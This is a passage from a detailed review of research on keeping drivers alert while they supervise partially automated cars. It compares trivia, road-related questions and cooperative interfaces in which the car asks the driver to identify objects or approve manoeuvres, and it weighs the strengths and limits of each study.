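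Drivers felt less sleepy after the drive with Vid, rating themselves 2.9 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.9, and their lane wander was about 12% lower. Heart rate and blinking did not change reliably. The experimenters also staged a hazard, in which a pedestrian walked out from behind a parked car towards the road. Drivers who had been talking to Vid released the accelerator an average of 559 feet, or between five and six seconds, before the hazard. The others did so only after passing it.

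The difference is striking, but the hazard appeared only in the second drive, so the comparison is between two small groups rather than between the same people with and without Vid. The paper reports no significance test. The experimenters had also silenced Vid shortly before the hazard by faking a lost signal. The result therefore concerns drivers who had just stopped talking, and losing Vid may itself have made them look up.

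### Trivia and phone calls in automated cars

*Fatigue In The Automated Vehicle* (Neubauer, Matthews and Saxby, 2014) tested whether trivia and phone calls would also help when the car did some or all of the driving. The 2023 paper describes the experiment more fully. The 180 participants, mostly students of about twenty, made a 45-minute simulated drive. A third drove manually, a third had automatic speed control but steered, and a third had both speed and steering automated. Within each group, a third played trivia, a third talked on a hands-free phone and a third did neither. The paper calls automatic speed control "partial" automation, but it is Level 1 on the SAE scale.

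The fully automated condition also differed slightly from Level 2, because drivers did not have to catch mistakes in how the car drove. They watched for a symbol in the corner of the screen to change shape, which it did about every ten minutes, and pressed the turn signal when they noticed the change.

The quiz and the phone calls took up two ten-minute periods, the second ending at the 40-minute mark. All drivers then took manual control, with no other task. Two minutes later, a van pulled out in front of them.

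Trivia and phone calls both reduced tiredness and helped drivers who were steering keep their lane. But neither made drivers brake sooner for the van or hit it less often. Automation made drivers less likely to brake at all. Three of the 60 manual drivers never braked, compared with ten of 60 with automatic speed control and 13 of 60 in fully automated cars. In all, 118 of the 180 drivers hit the van.

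This result fits the earlier finding that the benefit of trivia ends with the game. The van appeared after the quiz had finished, so the result does not show whether trivia helps or hinders drivers who are still playing when an emergency occurs.

Some other tasks did speed up reactions after automated driving. Matthews's *Accounting for Fatigue in Systems Design and Operations*, a presentation of the same research group's work, reports that drivers responded faster to an emergency if they had been replying to text messages while the car drove itself. Replying to texts while driving manually slowed their response. The texts also made drivers more distressed and less engaged. Trivia and phone calls kept drivers engaged but did not improve their response times. The 2023 paper also describes an experiment by Jarosch, Bellem and Bengler (2019), in which drivers braked sooner for a crashed car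 after a touchscreen quiz than after a monotonous monitoring task, although they felt no less sleepy.

Both tasks involve reading a screen. A driver may do that at Level 3, where the system watches the road, but a Level 2 driver who reads a text is not supervising the car. Spoken tasks look more promising. Mishler and Chen found that general-knowledge questions, which are unrelated to driving, reduced the vigilance decrement in a simulated partially automated car.

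Unprompted messages from a car could have a different effect from a quiz. *Examining Driver Vigilance in Partially Automated Vehicles* (2025), a three-page conference paper, is about push notifications. In *Examining Driver Attention in Automated Vehicles* (2025), a research proposal on the same subject, Proskurin and Greenlee planned to have people look for road hazards with and without secondary tasks. They expected notifications from the car's console to reduce vigilance and slow reactions. This prediction makes sense if supervising drivers are already overloaded, especially if they have to look at the console to read the message.

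### Feeling awake, keeping the lane and noticing a hazard

It is easy to say that a task "improves alertness" when it has improved only one of several things. The experiments that report separate outcomes give a mixed picture:

| Study and task | Feeling awake or engaged | Lane keeping | Response to a hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and Atchley: retelling stories late in the drive | Not reported | Better | Not reported |
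| Atchley and colleagues: word game late in the drive | No reliable difference in final scores | Better | Not reported |
| Large and colleagues: digital assistant | Better | Better | Earlier, just after the conversation |
| Neubauer and colleagues: trivia or phone | Better | Better, if steering | No difference two minutes after the task |
| Matthews: replying to texts during automation | Worse | Not reported | Faster after the automated drive |
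| Jarosch and colleagues: touchscreen quiz | No difference | Not reported | Faster |

Better lane keeping is the most consistent benefit, but it can be measured only in drivers who are steering. When the car keeps itself in the lane, lane wander measures the steering system's performance and could stay the same even if the driver were asleep. The 2023 paper therefore analysed lane keeping only for the drivers who had their hands on the wheel.

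How well a driver keeps to the lane is a doubtful measure of alertness, even in manual driving. In the 2014 experiment, people who played the word game at the start wandered less than those with no task (0.39 metres compared with 0.46), although nobody was tired yet. One explanation is that people new to a simulator correct their steering too often, and a distraction makes them do so less. Atchley and his colleagues think the improvement late in the drive did reflect alertness, because the brain recordings changed as well. That is plausible, but steadier driving alone would not be enough to show that people were more alert.

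A faster reaction can be ambiguous too. In the 2023 paper, drivers who reported more confusion braked sooner, and the paper suggests that they may have braked on impulse without fully understanding the situation. Above all, supervising drivers need to spot problems that the car has missed, and to do so during the task, but most of these experiments did not test whether they could.

### What separates a helpful task from a harmful one

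**Modality.** A supervising driver's eyes must stay free, which favours tasks based on listening and speaking. But the poor billboard recall of the group that played the word game throughout suggests that such tasks can still reduce what the driver takes in. In a survey by Adelberger, in *Boredom and Flow*, drivers reported that some secondary tasks relieved boredom without making them feel less safe. Adelberger concludes that suitable tasks are well practised and do not rely on vision. However, the survey relied on drivers' own impressions rather than an objective measure of safety, so it can't rule out that these tasks reduced what drivers took in.

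The 2008 comparison gives the clearest evidence on memory load, because the same truck drivers tried every task. They performed worse when they had to hold information in mind, but the very easy reaction task did not keep them alert. Trivia may have worked because it was moderately demanding or because it was more interesting. The story-retelling experiment suggests that a heavier memory load can still make steering steadier, so the harm may appear in other measures.

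Nobody has established how often drivers should be asked questions. The word game presented a new word every four seconds, while the story task gave drivers half a minute to reply and then left them alone for much of each block. The tasks also differed in content and difficulty, so comparing them does not reveal the best interval. A driver who can ignore a question when traffic gets busy is probably safer than one who feels obliged to answer, and drivers would feel less free to ignore questions if a company scored their answers.

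**Timing.** A task seems to help most when the driver is already flagging, and the benefit ends soon after the task does. The trivia game in the 2009 experiment began after an hour and the late word game after about 80 minutes, but most of the vigilance decrement happens in the first 15 minutes. A quiz would have to start much earlier to prevent it, and run for much of the journey because nobody knows when the automated system will fail. Over that time it may lose its novelty and start to distract the driver from the road.

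An unrelated task also gives the car little information about whether the driver is supervising it. Silence may mean that the driver has fallen asleep, but a correct answer to a question about a film shows only that the driver is awake and listening, and a driver looking at a phone could give the same answer.

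## Questions about the road and traffic

Driving-related prompts are questions that a person can answer only by looking at the road, the traffic or the vehicle's state. For example, Mishler and Chen asked, "Is the current speed limit 55 miles per hour?" Shipman's *How Simple Prompts Can Make Partially Automated Cars Safer* gives another example from experiments by Xiaolu Bai and Jing Feng at North Carolina State University: "Is the vehicle behind you following at a safe distance?"

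A question about the road or traffic should keep the driver mentally active, as trivia does. It should also bring the driver's eyes back to the road and leave the driver knowing something useful, such as the speed limit or the distance to the vehicle behind. The car can often check the answer against its sensors, which gives some evidence of whether the driver is supervising.

A correct answer to a yes-or-no question is weak evidence that the driver is watching the road, because a driver who guesses will be right about half the time. A driver who noticed the last speed sign can also answer a question about it without looking at the road again. And a driver who is looking for a sign or checking a mirror to answer a question may miss a car drifting across the centre line.

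Both research teams compared driving-related questions with unrelated ones in simulated partial automation. They disagree about which kind works better.

### Mishler and Chen: trivia helped and road questions did not

The 117 participants in Mishler and Chen's experiment were mostly about twenty years old and took part for course credit. Each watched a 45-minute video of a simulated drive on a desktop monitor. They had no steering wheel and never took over the driving. They had to press the space bar as fast as they could whenever an oncoming vehicle crossed the centre line, and each press made the car honk.

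A vehicle passed about every two seconds. Of the 1,350 vehicles, 68 crossed the line. Participants had five seconds to respond before the experimenters counted a miss. Everyone first completed a two-minute practice drive and had to catch at least four of its last five hazards.

The experimenters randomly assigned people to three groups. One group only watched for hazards. The other two also heard eight recorded questions at unpredictable points in the drive and answered yes or no aloud. One of these groups heard simple general knowledge questions ("Is January the first month of the year"), and the other heard questions about things visible on the drive. The two sets of questions were similar in length, and none coincided with a hazard.

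| | No questions | General knowledge | Driving-related |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards reported | 94.5% | 98.0% | 94.5% |
| Average misses out of 68 | 3.7 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| Sensitivity (A′) | 0.978 | 0.987 | 0.978 |
| Criterion (B″D) | 0.075 | −0.025 | 0.069 |
| Workload rating | 8.40 | 7.41 | 8.35 |

The general-knowledge group had more hits and higher sensitivity than both other groups, and was more willing to report a hazard. Workload ratings did not differ reliably. Asking eight easy questions prevented a little over two missed hazards per person in 45 minutes, while the eight road questions prevented none.

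Mishler and Chen report effect sizes as partial eta squared, the share of the otherwise unexplained variation that a factor accounts for. By a common rule of thumb, 0.01 is small, 0.06 medium and 0.14 large. The difference between groups had an effect size of 0.09 for hits, 0.05 for sensitivity and 0.08 for the criterion, so the type of question had a roughly medium effect.

Time had a bigger effect. Averaged over all three groups, performance changed as follows, with 17 hazards in each period:

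| Period | Hazards reported | Response time (ms) | Sensitivity (A′) | Criterion (B″D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 1,028 | 0.991 | −0.046 |
| 2 | 96.6% | 1,051 | 0.981 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 93.4% | 1,115 | 0.973 | 0.073 |
| 4 | 93.8% | 1,114 | 0.978 | 0.114 |

People missed more hazards, grew more reluctant to report them, took longer to respond and became worse at telling dangerous cars from harmless ones. The slower responses are the least alarming of these changes, because a car at 60 miles per hour travels only about eight feet in the extra 86 milliseconds.

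The hit rates suggest that general-knowledge questions slowed the decline in performance rather than just raising performance throughout. In the general-knowledge group, hits fell between the first and second periods and then held steady, whereas in the other two groups they fell again between the second and third. The criterion also shifted less in the general-knowledge group. But response times slowed about as much in every group, and the groups' sensitivity did not decline at reliably different rates. So some of the benefit may have come from people staying readier to press the key, rather than from seeing better.

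### The competition for vision

Mishler and Chen explain the result with multiple resource theory, which holds that people have partly separate supplies of attention for seeing and hearing, and that two tasks interfere more when they draw on the same supply. Watching for hazards is a visual task. A general-knowledge question requires only hearing and speech, so it can make the driver more alert without interfering much with that task, but a question about the road also requires the driver to look. By their explanation, the driving-related questions did make people more alert, but the extra visual work cancelled the benefit. They conclude that boredom and depleted attention both contribute to the vigilance decrement.

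The explanation is plausible, but its simplest version, that people missed hazards because they looked away to answer, is very unlikely to account for many misses. No hazard appeared while a question was being asked, and if people looked away for ten seconds per question, eight questions would take up 80 seconds of a 45-minute drive.

Any harm from the questions would have to last after people had answered them. The driving-related questions were all about things on the right-hand side of the road, while the hazards came from the opposite lane. After a question or two, people may have started checking the right-hand side for signs in case another question came. This is a guess, because nobody tracked their eyes, and Mishler and Chen did not analyse whether the answers were correct.

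They also suggest that a question works as a short break that interrupts daydreaming and lets the driver return to the road refreshed. That would explain the results without assuming that questions compete with the road for the driver's vision, because a question about January is a break from watching the road, unlike a question about a speed sign.

### Pressing the key was already an active task

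All participants, including those who heard no questions, were told that they were helping to train an automated vehicle and had to report every hazard they saw. The task was much like Uber's tagging, with a stated purpose and a key that participants could press without looking at it. In the part of the drive that contained hazards, one appeared about every 35 seconds, so participants had something to report far more often than they would on a quiet test route.

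The group with no questions still missed more hazards in the second period than in the first, and even more in the third. Asking people to report what they see and telling them that the reports are useful are therefore not enough to prevent the vigilance decrement.

Reporting hazards may have slowed it. No group watched without reporting, and such a group would be hard to test because experimenters need some response to know whether a person has noticed a hazard. Students working for course credit may also not have cared much about the vehicle's training. A paid test driver who knew that engineers would read each report might do better. The design had a clear advantage over tagging because the experimenters knew where all 68 hazards were and could count the misses.

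### Bai and Feng: road questions helped until drivers had a better offer

Bai and Feng's *Awaking the disengaged*, published in January 2025, tested prompts in a driving simulator with steering and pedals. A beep sounded, a text message appeared with a question, and the driver answered it. Some questions were about the drive, and others were everyday conversation, such as "Did you eat breakfast this morning?" In the first experiment, the prompts came about once a minute.

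Each of 24 people made six drives, all of which required them to take over at some point. Two drives had driving-related prompts, two had everyday prompts and two had none. In each pair, one drive included a notification when the driver needed to take over. Drivers could also do other things, such as use their phones, as many people do in real cars.

Driving-related prompts worked best in these conditions. Drivers who received them monitored the road and took over better, reacted faster and crashed less often. Shipman reports that everyday questions also helped, but less. Feng's explanation is that any question can keep a bored driver's workload from dropping too low, and that thinking about the road has an additional benefit.

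In the second experiment, another 24 people did the same six drives, but could earn money by solving anagrams on a phone. Performance got worse in every condition, and the prompts made almost no difference. Bai and Feng conclude that driving-related prompts cannot compete with a demanding and rewarding activity.

I would draw that conclusion a little more cautiously. Anagrams are hard, and these also paid money, so the experiment can't separate the effects of mental effort and money. This matters for design because a simpler question might work if drivers had no attention left for the original one, but not if they had decided that anagrams were a better use of their time. In that case, they might need a reason to care about the answer.

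*An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* (2025) offers some support for the second possibility. In its two experiments, people did a driving-based tracking task for about 12 minutes while responding to some signals and ignoring others. The pattern of decline fitted the overload and underload accounts, but also the opportunity-cost account, in which people withdraw effort from a task when something else seems more worthwhile. Being paid to solve anagrams on a phone is an unusually clear example of such an alternative.

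The drivers in the first experiment could also switch between activities or do nothing, while those in the second had one activity with a reward attached. This difference alone could matter. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Task-specific versus free-choice non-driving-related tasks*, tested 32 people in a Level 3 simulator and found that the variety of side activities and how often people switched between them affected takeovers.

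The abstract and Shipman's account give no effect sizes for Bai and Feng's results, so readers cannot tell whether driving-related prompts saved a tenth of a second or a full second. They also leave unclear whether the prompts helped as much when no notification announced the takeover, which is the harder case for a Level 2 driver because the car may fail silently. The second experiment, with 24 people, may have been too small to detect a modest effect of the prompts.

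### Why the two teams disagree

Both teams found that questions unrelated to driving were better than no questions, but they disagree on whether questions about the road are even better or don't help at all.

I think the most convincing explanation is that the two studies differed in what else drivers could look at. Mishler and Chen's participants sat in front of a screen with one task and no phone. Their minds may have wandered, but they had little else to look at, so a question that directed their eyes to the road helped very little. Bai and Feng's drivers could be looking at a phone when the prompt arrived, and a question about the traffic gave them a reason to stop that a question about breakfast did not. The anagram result also fits, because a prompt can draw drivers away from a phone only if they are willing to stop using it.

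Mishler and Chen's questions were all spoken, so the general-knowledge ones didn't require drivers to look away from the road. Bai and Feng's prompts were text messages, and drivers had to read even the one about breakfast. Every message therefore took their eyes off the road for a moment, but only the driving-related ones then prompted them to look back at it. This difference between spoken and written prompts could by itself reverse the ranking of driving-related and unrelated questions, even if the drivers in the two studies were alike.

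**What the experimenters measured.** Pressing a key when a car crosses a line requires noticing only one type of event, while taking over requires knowing roughly what is happening around the car and then steering or braking. A driver who has just checked the speed limit and the mirrors may be better prepared to take over but no quicker to spot an oncoming car. Measures of monitoring also favour driving-related prompts almost automatically, because drivers have to look at the road to answer them, so the faster takeovers are better evidence that the prompts help.

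How often the questions came seems less important. Bai and Feng's drivers got about one a minute, and Mishler and Chen's got one every five or six minutes. If the effect of a question fades quickly, as it did in the earlier trivia experiments, the slower rate would leave most of the drive uncovered. But Mishler and Chen's general-knowledge questions came at the slower rate too, and they helped. Frequency can explain the disagreement only if questions about the road need more repetition than questions about January, and nobody has shown that. (More frequent questions may also wear out sooner, as drivers get used to them.)

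Mishler and Chen's own explanation is visual load, and the closest independent test of it comes from research on commentary driving. Commentary drivers describe aloud what they see, what might happen and what they will do about it, which amounts to answering questions about the road continuously. In *Producing a commentary slows concurrent hazard perception responses*, Young, Chapman and Crundall (2014) found that people who gave a commentary while watching for hazards responded more slowly than people who kept silent. A shorter, clipped style of commentary did no better. The speakers looked at the hazard just as soon as the silent group, so the delay seems to have arisen after looking, perhaps because planning the next sentence slowed the decision to respond.

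*Commentary driver training* (Young, Crundall and Chapman, 2017) describes a later experiment that complicates this. 46 people watched a half-hour driving video, some with an expert's commentary and the rest without sound. Half of each group then commented aloud while watching for hazards in two sets of clips. Among the people who spoke, those who had heard the expert caught fewer hazards and responded more slowly than those who hadn't, presumably because imitating an expert is more work than saying what comes to mind. Untrained speakers were about as accurate and as fast as untrained people who kept silent. In the second set of clips, the speakers looked at the hazards later than the silent group did, which doesn't match the earlier experiment. Each of the four groups had only about ten people, so I wouldn't rely heavily on either pattern.

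Answering a yes-or-no question every few minutes is much more like making an untrained remark than giving an expert commentary. So although these experiments show that talking about the road can interfere with watching it, they give little reason to expect that eight short questions would.

People who supervise other machines have had similar trouble. Researchers sometimes question air traffic controllers and pilots during a task to measure how well they understand the situation. Strybel and colleagues note that in some studies this reduced performance and raised workload. Cummings describes a missile-control simulation in which operators also answered questions by instant message. Some became fixated on the messages and neglected the missiles. A driver might treat answering the car's questions as the main job, especially if the answers are scored.

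Chance may also explain part of the difference between Mishler and Chen's groups, which was about two hazards out of 68. The result is statistically reliable, but a single experiment in which most people caught nearly every hazard isn't a secure basis for preferring trivia.

### Newer experiments in 2025 and 2026

None of the newer experiments directly replicates either team's work. Part of the background result did appear again in *Mind the road* (2025), where responses in a hazard-detection task slowed slightly over time under partial automation but stayed fairly stable in manual driving. That experiment does not show what effect questions have.

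In the closest newer test of questions about the surroundings, *Small Talk, Big Impact?*, Cockram, Yu and colleagues (2025) put 40 people in a modified Renault on a closed track in Australia. The car drove itself at up to 50 kilometres per hour with a safety driver alongside. Its automation was Level 3, so participants did not have to watch the road.

The session built up to boredom on purpose:

1. Participants spent half an hour watching short documentaries while the car drove varied routes and asked them to take over three times.
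2. The safety driver turned the videos off, and the car began seven identical three-minute laps.
3. On the sixth lap, 25 of the participants had a two-minute conversation with a voice assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4. It asked things like "What do you see around us?" and whether they had noticed any wildlife near the track. The other 15 participants heard nothing.
4. Everyone rated their sleepiness on a nine-point scale before the drive, at the start of the fifth lap and at the start of the seventh.

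The two groups were about equally sleepy before the conversation. Afterwards, those who had talked to the assistant felt more awake and were less sleepy than the silent group. The difference in how the groups changed was statistically significant (p = 0.006), with a medium to large effect (eta squared = 0.13). In video from inside the car, people also looked around more once the assistant prompted them, while the silent group showed no such change.

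This supports the idea that a question about the surroundings gets people to look at them, but it is weaker evidence about safety. The experimenters had no eye tracker, so they could not tell whether people were looking at the road or searching the verge for kangaroos, and they left the final takeover out of their analysis. Sleepiness ratings are also easy to influence, because someone who has just talked about staying alert can guess what answer the experimenter hopes for. One person who heard the assistant only in a demonstration after the drive worried that "some people might take their eyes off the road, literally".

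Participants had less frequent exchanges in mind than Bai and Feng's one prompt a minute. One suggested two or three minutes of conversation every 20 minutes, "nothing more". Another expected people to get annoyed quickly and thought regulations would have to require a spoken check every ten minutes.

Cockram and colleagues also summarise simulator research on talking cars. Mahajan and others found that a voice that spoke every three minutes, mixing hazard alerts with reminders and chat, left drivers less sleepy on a half-hour Level 3 drive. In a follow-up, drivers with the voice were 39% more likely to take over successfully. Huang and others found that both frequent and infrequent conversation with a system based on a language model raised arousal in brain recordings, which is another hint that the exact rate may not matter much. Bier and others found that a game with quiz questions linked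 to the drive delayed fatigue, but so did a human co-driver.

These studies all compare talking with silence, or one talking companion with another. None compares questions about the road with equally frequent questions about something else, so they can't settle the disagreement.

### An experiment that could settle it

An experiment to settle the question would combine the two designs. Drivers in a simulator with a steering wheel would hear questions about the road, general-knowledge questions or no questions. Half of each group would have their phones within reach, and the other half would have nothing else to do. Every driver would face hazards without warning from the car, some just after a question and some several minutes later, and would have to take over at the end. The experimenters would track the drivers' eyes and score their answers. They could also test frequency by asking half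 the drivers in each question group one question a minute and the other half one every five or six minutes.

The explanations then predict different results:

| If the disagreement comes from | The experiment should find that |
|---|---|
| Competing activities | Road questions beat general knowledge when phones are available, and not otherwise |
| Visual load | Road questions lead to extra misses shortly after each question, most of all when the answer and the hazard are on opposite sides of the road |
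| The outcome measured | The same drivers take over better after road questions but notice no more hazards |
| Frequency | Road questions help at one a minute and not at one every five or six minutes |

Showing the questions on a screen to some drivers would test whether Bai and Feng's everyday prompts were less effective because they were shown as text. The hazards would need to be harder to see than Mishler and Chen's, because people who score 98.7% at the start have almost no room to improve with any question.

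The full design would need several hundred people. Researchers could start more cheaply by repeating Mishler and Chen's 45-minute video with the same three groups and letting participants keep their phones on the desk.

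## Identifying objects and approving manoeuvres for the car

The questions about speed limits and following distances served only to keep the driver involved. Other researchers have built systems in which the car needs the driver's answers. When the car meets a sign it can't classify or a van it can't see past, it asks the driver and acts on the reply. The driver supplies one piece of information or one decision, while the car continues to steer and brake.

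Most of these designs are for Level 3 or above, where the driver may look away until the car issues a request. Their inventors mainly wanted to avoid takeovers, because people who have just resumed control tend to steer unsteadily and follow too closely. They were not trying to keep a Level 2 driver attentive, and their experiments provide little evidence on whether such requests would do so.

### One exchange, step by step

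Colley, Askari and colleagues (2021), in *ORIAS*, give the fullest account of how the car should behave. They assume a car travelling at 50 km/h through a town, with sensors that reach about 100 metres ahead:

1. The car detects a road sign but can't classify it with enough confidence, perhaps because the sign is bent or covered in graffiti.
2. A sound alerts the driver. A central touchscreen, which shows live video of the road throughout the drive, highlights the sign and offers some likely answers, along with "irrelevant" and "other".
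3. The car holds its speed for about 4.4 seconds, in case the driver answers quickly or a closer view settles the matter.
4. The driver touches an answer or says it aloud. If the answer is too vague, the car asks for a more precise one. It also checks that the answer is plausible, since a 100 km/h limit in a town is probably a mistake.
5. If no answer comes, the car brakes gently for another 5.6 seconds, stops at the sign and asks the driver to take over.
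6. Before the car will drive itself again, it repeats the question, unless it can get the information elsewhere, such as from a map.

The driver therefore has ten seconds in all, but only at town speeds. At 80 km/h the same gentle braking takes about 99 metres, so the car would have to start slowing as soon as it detected the sign. Colley and colleagues accept that fast or winding roads may leave too little time. They suggest that the car pull over to the kerb, because stopping in the road could surprise the driver behind.

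The fallback is less awkward when the car asks permission for an optional manoeuvre. If the driver ignores an offer to overtake, the car stays behind the slower vehicle and the only consequence is a longer trip.

### Naming a sign or choosing what to do

The idea behind ORIAS came from *CooperationCaptcha* (Walch, Colley and Weber, 2019), which is named after the website tests in which people pick out objects in pictures. In a simulator, 28 people played a game like Tetris on a phone while a film of a real drive ran in front of them. On each of two drives, the car asked them to identify eight objects, mostly signs. On one drive they chose from a set of pictures on a touchscreen, and on the other they pressed a microphone button and named the object.

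People took 4.0 seconds on average to choose a picture, and they chose the right one 87.5% of the time. Naming the object aloud took 5.4 seconds on average. The spoken answers were harder for a car to use, because some people said only "sign" or "irrelevant". One person spent nearly seven seconds describing "a sign where it says what is in the city".

Afterwards, 25 of the 28 participants said they had hardly looked at the road, whether or not the car was asking them something. They had answered from the picture on the touchscreen. A person can therefore answer nearly every question correctly without supervising the car at all, though that may be good enough if the car only needs a label. The still picture was also a poor guide when the answer depended on the surroundings or on change over time, as with a blinking traffic light.

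ORIAS replaced the still picture with live video. Colley and his co-authors then tested whether drivers should name a sign or tell the car what to do about it. Twenty people in their twenties drove past the same eight signs twice, once for each task, in a simulated German town with no other traffic.

| | Naming the sign | Choosing the action |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 8 | 6.75 | 4.5 |
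| Correct answers, accepting "irrelevant" or "ignore" where valid | 7.3 | 6.8 |
| Average answer time | 5.9 s | 6.4 s |
| Mental demand (20-point scale) | 7.3 | 10.4 |
| Usability (out of 100) | 82.5 | 72.9 |

All these differences were statistically significant except the one in answer time. With both versions, participants took longer on average to answer than the 4.4 seconds for which the car is meant to hold its speed. One participant said the car's slowing felt like pressure to decide.

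Drivers rated their awareness of the situation the same on average in both versions, although choosing an action might seem better for attention because the right action can depend on what else is happening. For example, when asked later what they would tell the car at a sign warning of children, one participant said to ignore it "as no children are visible". The similar ratings may be due to the empty streets, which gave drivers little to be aware of.

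### Judging whether a pedestrian will cross

People can often tell from small cues whether a pedestrian is about to step into the road, which is hard for software. In *Recognition Assistance Interface for Human-Automation Cooperation in Pedestrian Risk Prediction*, Kuribayashi, Takeuchi and colleagues (2023) asked drivers to make only that judgement. Eighteen people aged 22 to 55 played Tetris in a simulated car travelling at 40 to 50 km/h. After 90 to 120 seconds of play, an alarm drew their attention to a pedestrian at the roadside. Some pedestrians were about to cross, while others were looking at a phone or facing away from the road.

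The car started braking for every such pedestrian six seconds after the alarm unless the driver indicated that the pedestrian would not cross. Drivers did this either by touching the pedestrian on a screen or by pressing a button on the steering wheel. On other drives, included for comparison, they overrode the braking with the accelerator.

When people used the touchscreen, the car did the right thing in 91% of encounters, compared with 79% for the button and 87% to 89% for the accelerator. The car's speed was also steadiest with the touchscreen. The touchscreen and the button both took less effort than the accelerator. People liked the button best, although it was the least accurate.

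If the driver does nothing, the car stops for a pedestrian who may not be crossing, which is safe. A wrong answer is more dangerous because the car may not stop for a pedestrian who is crossing. This happened in eight of 53 encounters with the button and four of 53 with the touchscreen. In the full design, emergency braking would stop the car in those cases, but the simulator did not include it.

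### Looking past a slower vehicle

A car close behind a slower one can't detect oncoming traffic, and a person may have a better view. In *Cooperative Overtaking*, Walch, Woide and colleagues (2019) tested a system that asks the driver to approve overtaking. The 32 participants, whose average age was 24, did a memory task on a touchscreen while the car drove in a simulator. When the car caught up with a slower one, the question "Would you like to overtake?" replaced the task. Drivers approved by clicking a button, or by holding it down until the car had changed lanes. Either the driver or the system could cancel as the car pulled out and its sensors could reach further.

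The road ahead was clear for the first 12 requests. On the 13th, without warning, a car was approaching at 100 km/h from about 246 metres away. Only eight of the 32 drivers waited for it to pass. Four approved the manoeuvre too early but cancelled in time, and the system had to step in for the other 20.

That failure rate can't be used to predict failures on real roads, because the experimenters made mistakes likely by having the car follow only 18 metres behind the slower one. Some drivers may also have relied on the system to catch errors, and one admitted approving the manoeuvre to get a better view. But the drivers had also just received 12 requests in a row for which "yes" was the right answer. If approval is nearly always the right response to a car's requests, drivers may stop checking.

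Letting drivers check the road before they approve a manoeuvre seems to help. In *Should I stay or Should I go?* (Pichen, Figalová and Baumann, 2022), 27 people could move the car sideways within its lane to see past a van before deciding. They did so in 83% of trials. In 486 trials, only five of their approvals made an oncoming vehicle brake or caused a collision. The two experiments used different traffic, so their error rates aren't directly comparable.

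Between the request and the approval, drivers looked at the road ahead 97% of the time when they used the steering wheel and indicator, but 77% when they used a touchscreen. This is a good reason to give supervising drivers controls they can find without looking.

### Stepping in by choice, and earning points

*Strong Together* (2020) let drivers decide when to get involved. In a simulator, 24 people encountered a pedestrian who stood at a crossing without meaning to cross, and a left turn through a stream of oncoming cars. Without the driver's help, the car waited half a minute at the crossing. Drivers could speed things up with "Go" and "Stop" buttons, or through a longer on-screen dialogue that showed what the car was waiting for. The car would not take an unsafe gap even if the driver chose it.

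People got through the crossing in an average of 13 seconds with the buttons, 14 seconds when they took over the driving, and 24 seconds with the dialogue. They felt more competent and more in control with either the buttons or the dialogue than when the car did everything.

Participants also said that both versions demanded much more attention than full automation, though less than taking over, and a few complained about this demand. It may help supervision, because a driver who can step in at any time has a reason to keep watching. But participants gave these ratings after the drive, and nobody recorded where they had looked.

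Another approach is to reward the driver for taking part. *Using gamification to motivate human cooperation in a lane-change scenario* (Lütteken, Zimmermann and Bengler, 2016) describes a points system for lane changes. A driver stuck behind a lorry asks a driver in the faster lane to open a gap. The driver who agrees loses about a second but earns points to use for similar requests later.

*Carrot and stick* (Zimmermann, Schopf and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with this system in which 39 people were under pressure to arrive on time. They accepted 67% of requests when there was no reward, 87% when they earned points, and 86% when a coloured mark showed how cooperative each driver had recently been. Drivers in the faster lane had 6.3 seconds to reply and missed the deadline in fewer than 3% of cases.

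Rewards can therefore change the answer a driver gives. They might also help when drivers have competing activities, such as the paid anagrams that made road questions almost useless in Bai and Feng's second experiment. But these requests came about once a minute, and Zimmermann and colleagues ask whether the effect would last.

### The time between requests

A supervising driver has to watch the road between requests as well as during them. Few of these experiments measured whether people did:

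| Study | Main measures | Evidence on attention between requests |
|---|---|---|
| Walch and colleagues, labelling | Answer time, accuracy, workload, usability | Drivers' own reports that they hardly looked at the road |
| Colley and colleagues | Answer time, accuracy, takeovers, workload, trust | Questionnaire on awareness after each drive |
| Kuribayashi and colleagues | Accuracy, speed control, workload, preference | None |
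| Walch and colleagues, overtaking | Approvals, cancellations, workload, usability | Eye tracking from about 20 seconds before each request |
| Pichen and colleagues | Approvals, sideways moves, usability, trust | None (eye tracking began with the request) |
| *Strong Together* | Feelings of competence and control, workload, time | Ratings of how much attention the drive demanded |
| Zimmermann and colleagues | Acceptance, decision time, punctuality | None |

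The overtaking experiment has the best data. In the 20 or so seconds before a request, drivers typically looked ahead for 19.0 seconds with the easier memory task and 12.7 seconds with the harder one. But the recording began when the slower car appeared on the dashboard display, and after a few trials drivers could tell that a request was coming. The result is therefore weak evidence of how long they would look ahead on a long stretch of empty road.

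In several of the other experiments, the researchers had people play games between requests to distract them. That is a fair way to test a Level 3 car, but it means these experiments can't show whether requests keep a Level 2 driver watching.

The gap in the evidence matters most when requests are rare. The advanced system described earlier needed its driver only once every few hours. If requests came that often and each answer took six seconds, the task would occupy less than 0.1 per cent of the drive, and the vigilance decrement would set in long before the first request.

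The answer times also come from people who had practised minutes earlier and expected more questions. After three quiet hours, a driver might take much longer to understand a request from the car. As with tagging, the task disappears as the software improves, which is when watching becomes hardest.

### Errors that produce no question

Even if the car asked more often, it could ask only about problems it had detected, which is the main weakness of these designs. Recognition software typically gives each possible label a confidence score, and the car asks when the best score falls below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 90%, and a dirty sign scores 55% as a 30 km/h limit and 40% as an 80 km/h limit. The car asks, and the driver identifies the correct limit. If the dirt instead makes the sign score 97% as an 80 km/h limit, the car speeds up without asking the driver. Colley and colleagues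 say that ORIAS works only in a car that can tell when it has failed to classify an object, and that they don't currently intend it for things the car fails to perceive.

Even with accurate confidence scores, the car would mislabel some signs without asking the driver. If the software labels 10,000 signs with 99% confidence and that confidence is accurate, about 100 of the labels will be wrong. A car that asks the driver only when confidence is below 90% would not ask about any of them. Raising the threshold to 99.5% would include those 100 signs, but the car would then have to ask about all 10,000.

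Supervising drivers are needed in large part to catch these silent errors. A driver could answer every request correctly and still miss all of these errors. Requests might even make drivers more likely to miss them, if drivers come to assume that the car has interpreted everything correctly whenever it makes no request.

The software may also detect its own uncertainty too late for the operator's answer to be useful. In the Tempe crash, the software began switching between classifications of Elaine Herzberg 5.2 seconds before impact. A designer could have made this switching trigger a request for the operator to identify the object, but an answer that took four to six seconds would have left almost no time to brake. The request might have helped more by alerting the operator than by getting an answer, provided that it made the operator look at the road rather than at a picture of it.

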